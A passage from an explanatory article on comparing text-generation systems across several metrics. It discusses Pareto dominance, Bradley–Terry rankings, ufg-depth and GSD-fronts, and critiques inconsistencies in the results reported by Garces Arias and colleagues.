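| Metrics | Chance that one of two systems dominates | Average size of the front among 20 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 25% | 7.3 |
| 5 | 6% | 14.2 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 19.7 |

Real metrics aren't independent. The front is smaller when they mostly agree and larger when they conflict, as coherence and diversity do.

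### Dominance among 354 systems

In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias and colleagues tested six models with 59 decoding settings each, for a total of 354 systems. Every system continued 5,261 prompts, producing 1,862,394 texts. For each prompt, they checked which systems dominated which others on coherence, diversity and perplexity.

They report 124,962 comparisons, but this counts every pair in both directions, so there are 62,481 different pairs. In very few of these did one system dominate the other consistently:

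| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Pairs with dominance on at least 90% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1,314 | 75 (0.1%) |
| News | 2,000 | 878 (1.4%) |
| Fiction | 1,947 | 546 (0.9%) |

This is partly because coherence and diversity conflict. Dominance on individual prompts was much more common. For the Wikipedia prompts, the first system dominated the second on at least one prompt in about three quarters of the 124,962 comparisons.

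The figures for all prompts combined can't be right. Garces Arias and colleagues report 2,990 pairs with dominance on at least 90% of the 5,261 prompts, but they also report that the most frequent case of dominance occurred on 4,601 prompts, which is 87%. A pair that reaches 90% overall must also reach it in at least one of the three collections, so there can be at most 75 + 878 + 546 = 1,499 such pairs.

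### Forcing a full order

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of pairwise contests into a strength for each competitor, much as chess ratings do. The extended version also allows ties, and Garces Arias and colleagues count a prompt as a tie when neither system dominates. Each system i gets a "worth" πᵢ, and the worths of all systems add up to 1. For systems i and j, the model expects wins for i, wins for j and ties in the proportions

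πᵢ : πⱼ : ν × √(πᵢ × πⱼ),

where ν determines how common ties are. With worths of 0.04 and 0.01 and a ν of 8, the proportions are 0.04 : 0.01 : 0.16. The first system wins 19% of the comparisons, the second wins 5%, and 76% are ties.

Two systems almost never get exactly the same worth, so the model produces a full ranking. On the Wikipedia prompts, the top four systems all used Mistral 7B with contrastive search:

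| α | k | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.030 |

By these estimates, the first system would win only about 56% of its decided comparisons with the second.

The ranking also depends on which systems are compared. When all systems answer the same prompts, sorting them by worth gives the same order as sorting them by how often they dominate others minus how often others dominate them. A system can therefore rise by dominating weak systems, even if it never dominates another top system. A system can also rank high by rarely being dominated. Few systems can match beam search's coherence, so few dominate it, even when its text is repetitive. Qwen 2 with a beam width of 50, for example, came eighth on the Wikipedia prompts.

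The model treats the comparisons as independent, although each text appears in 353 of them. It also can't distinguish two equally good texts from two texts with opposite strengths, because it counts both cases as ties.

### Conflicts between the tables

Garces Arias and colleagues report inconsistent winners. Mistral with α = 0.4 and k = 10 is listed in their summary table as the Bradley–Terry winner on Wikipedia, but it is sixth in their detailed results, behind the four systems above and one other. For all prompts combined, the winner in their text is the system with α = 0.6 and k = 15, but the one with α = 0.4 and k = 10 is first in the detailed table. They probably swapped the two winners.

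A more serious problem concerns contrastive search with k = 1. With only one candidate per token, α can't matter, so all values of α should produce the same text, as should top-k sampling with k = 1. Yet the Bradley–Terry worths for Falcon 2, over all prompts, differ widely:

| Setting | Worth |
|---|---|
| Contrastive search, α = 0.2, k = 1 | 0.0032 |
| Contrastive search, α = 0.4, k = 1 | 0.0039 |
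| Contrastive search, α = 0.6, k = 1 | 0.0019 |
| Contrastive search, α = 0.8, k = 1 | 0.0003 |
| Contrastive search, α = 1.0, k = 1 | 0.0002 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 1 | 0.0011 |

The paper also lists 13 cases in which one system dominated another on every prompt of a collection. Twelve of them compare two settings of the same model with k = 1, which should have tied on every prompt.

The problem affects the comparison with Q\*Text, the composite of the same three metrics. Falcon 2 with α = 0.8 and k = 1 had the highest average Q\*Text score on Wikipedia, but the Bradley–Terry model puts it among the bottom 50 of the 354 systems over all prompts. Some disagreement is expected because Q\*Text uses the size of differences and penalises repetition heavily. But across all six models, the top Q\*Text score went to a text with α = 0.8 and k = 1 on 2,138 prompts and to one with α = 0.2 and k = 1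 on only four. Until someone explains why supposedly identical texts got such different scores, the Q\*Text winner means little. The top four Bradley–Terry systems on Wikipedia all have k of at least 3, so the problem doesn't affect their own texts, though it may affect their worths through comparisons with the faulty settings.

### Finding the most typical partial order

Union-free generic depth (ufg-depth) keeps incomparable systems incomparable. It starts with one partial order per prompt and looks for the most central one, roughly as a median is the most central of a set of numbers. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of partial orders, describes ufg-depth's key property as treating each order as a whole instead of splitting it into pairwise comparisons.

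The method measures how central a partial order is by its depth. It takes sets of observed orders and finds every partial order that lies between the orders in each set. A partial order lies between them if it contains every domination they all share and only dominations found in at least one of them. Its depth is the share of sets it lies between, with more weight for sets of common orders. The calculation leaves out sets with no other orders between their members, and sets that smaller sets could replace without loss.

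Suppose three prompts each produce a single domination: A over B, A over C, and B over C. Any two of these orders form a usable set, and so do all three. Each of the three pairs has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the set of three has a weight of 1/27, so the total is 10/27.

| Partial order | Sets it lies between | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| No dominations | All four | 1.0 |
| A over B | Two pairs and the set of three | 0.7 |
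| A over B and over C | One pair and the set of three | 0.4 |
| A over B, A over C, B over C | The set of three | 0.1 |

The order with no dominations gets the maximum depth, although every prompt produced one. It lies between any two orders that have no domination in common. The ranking A, B, C gets the lowest depth in the table, although it is consistent with all three prompts. (Similarly, for points arranged in a ring, the geometric measure on which ufg-depth is based finds the greatest depth at the empty centre.)

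Garces Arias and colleagues applied ufg-depth to the top four Bradley–Terry systems on the Wikipedia prompts. The order with all four systems incomparable had the highest depth, 0.977, and they concluded that the full ranking had been misleading. According to their appendix, however, this order occurred on only one of the 1,314 prompts. On all the others, at least one system dominated another. The most common order occurred on 646 prompts and had the lowest depth. In that order, the system with α = 0.4 and k = 3 dominated the one with α = 0.4 and k = 20, and the Bradley–Terry model ranks the two the same way.

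According to the appendix, almost no set of orders has a domination that all its orders share, so the order without dominations lies between the orders in nearly every set. The result therefore shows that dominations differ from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't show that the systems are usually incomparable. A table of how often each of the four systems dominated each of the others would be easier to interpret.

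Depth may be more useful for examining a test set than for choosing a system. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) compared three algorithms for training neural networks by speed and performance on eight test problems. The most typical order had a depth of 0.65 and occurred more than once. The least typical, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older kind of network on *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat two refinements of it. A test set's designer could use such a result to decide whether an unusual problem belongs in it.

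The analysis also requires a lot of computation, which in the worst case doubles with every additional prompt. Garces Arias and colleagues therefore limited it to four systems.

### Combining numerical scores with ratings

Averaging human ratings is also a problem because it assumes equal steps between them. On a five-point scale, 4 is better than 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. Such a scale is ordinal. Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) avoids the assumption of equal steps by considering every scoring rule compatible with the order of the ratings.

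Suppose three systems each write two texts. System A gets ratings of 3 and 3, B gets 1 and 5, and C gets 2 and 5. C dominates B because they tie on one text and any compatible rule ranks 2 above 1 on the other. A and B both average 3 but are incomparable, because a rule that gives more weight to the step from 1 to 3 than to the step from 3 to 5 ranks A higher, and a rule that does the opposite ranks B higher.

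With several metrics, a compatible rule must score one text at least as high as another if the first is at least as good on every metric. The rule must also respect the size of differences on numerical metrics. For example, raising a numerical score by 20 points and a rating from 2 to 4 must count for at least as much as raising the score by 10 points and the rating from 3 to 4. One system dominates another if its average score is at least as high under every compatible rule. The GSD-front contains the systems that no other system strictly dominates.

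Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues introduced the GSD-front in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* to compare classification programs. It is never larger than a front that requires dominance on every prompt. Barring ties, it is at least as large as the Pareto front of the average scores, because each metric's own scale is one of the compatible rules.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, applied it to the 50 prompts and six continuations per prompt that Garcés Arias later reanalysed. They combined Q\*Text with the ratings of two of the paper's authors, who didn't know where each text came from. These are the averages:

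| Source of the text | Q\*Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Nucleus sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Top-k sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

On these averages alone, human text dominates all five decoding methods. The three sampling methods come next, followed by contrastive search and then beam search. The sampling methods are incomparable with one another because Q\*Text ranks them in the reverse order from both raters. The partial order is informative here because it ranks 12 of the 15 pairs and leaves unranked only the three on which the evidence conflicts.

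The paper's test addresses a narrower question, whether human text belongs on the GSD-front. It compares human text with each strategy in turn for evidence that the strategy doesn't dominate human text. All five comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Testing five times doesn't inflate the false-positive rate here, because the conclusion requires all five results to be significant. But Garces Arias and colleagues stress that being on the front doesn't make human text better than the five strategies.

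The result is also fragile, because it remains significant only if at most one of the 50 prompts comes from a different population than the rest. But half of the prompts came from Wikipedia and half from news. The claim to avoid arbitrary weights is only partly true, because Q\*Text is itself a weighted composite. Using coherence, diversity and perplexity as separate metrics would avoid those weights but make it rarer for one system to dominate another.

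GSD can be very conservative. If a strong system gets a 4 on every text and a weak one gets one 5 and the rest 1s, the strong system doesn't dominate, because some compatible rule assigns a 5 an enormous value. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) offers a less rigid approach for language models that measures how far a comparison is from full dominance. Setting up the GSD calculation can also be slow. In the worst case, the time grows with the fourth power of the problem's size, so doubling the size could take 16 times as long.

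### Narrowing the front

Someone who can deploy only one system still has to choose among the three on the front. One way to narrow the choice is to set a minimum score on an important metric. If summaries must score at least 80 for accuracy, D drops out of the first example and only A and B remain. The minimum should be based on how the system will be used, as the hospital's was. A system that misses it by half a point on a small test set may have missed it by chance.

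Another remedy is to state a range of weights. Suppose accuracy gets some share of the weight, and coverage and fluency split the rest equally. D has the highest average if accuracy gets less than 28% of the weight, B if it gets between 28% and 53%, and A if it gets more. Someone who is sure only that accuracy deserves between 30% and 50% can choose B without settling on an exact figure. With a range of 40% to 60%, either A or B could have the highest average. One system beats another throughout a range if it does so at both ends, because the difference between their averages changes linearly with accuracy's weight.

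*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) builds this idea into the design of a benchmark, which specifies in advance which weightings users may request when comparing models. It can allow only one weighting, which gives an ordinary composite score, or every possible weighting.

Even when every possible set of weights is considered, ranking by weighted average can exclude systems on the front. Suppose system A scores 90 on one metric and 70 on another, system B scores 70 and 90, and system C scores 78 on both. Neither A nor B dominates C, so C is on the front. But C never has the highest weighted average, because A or B averages at least 80 whatever the weights. C could still be the right choice for someone who needs at least 75 on both metrics, so the evaluator should apply any minimum scores before the weights.
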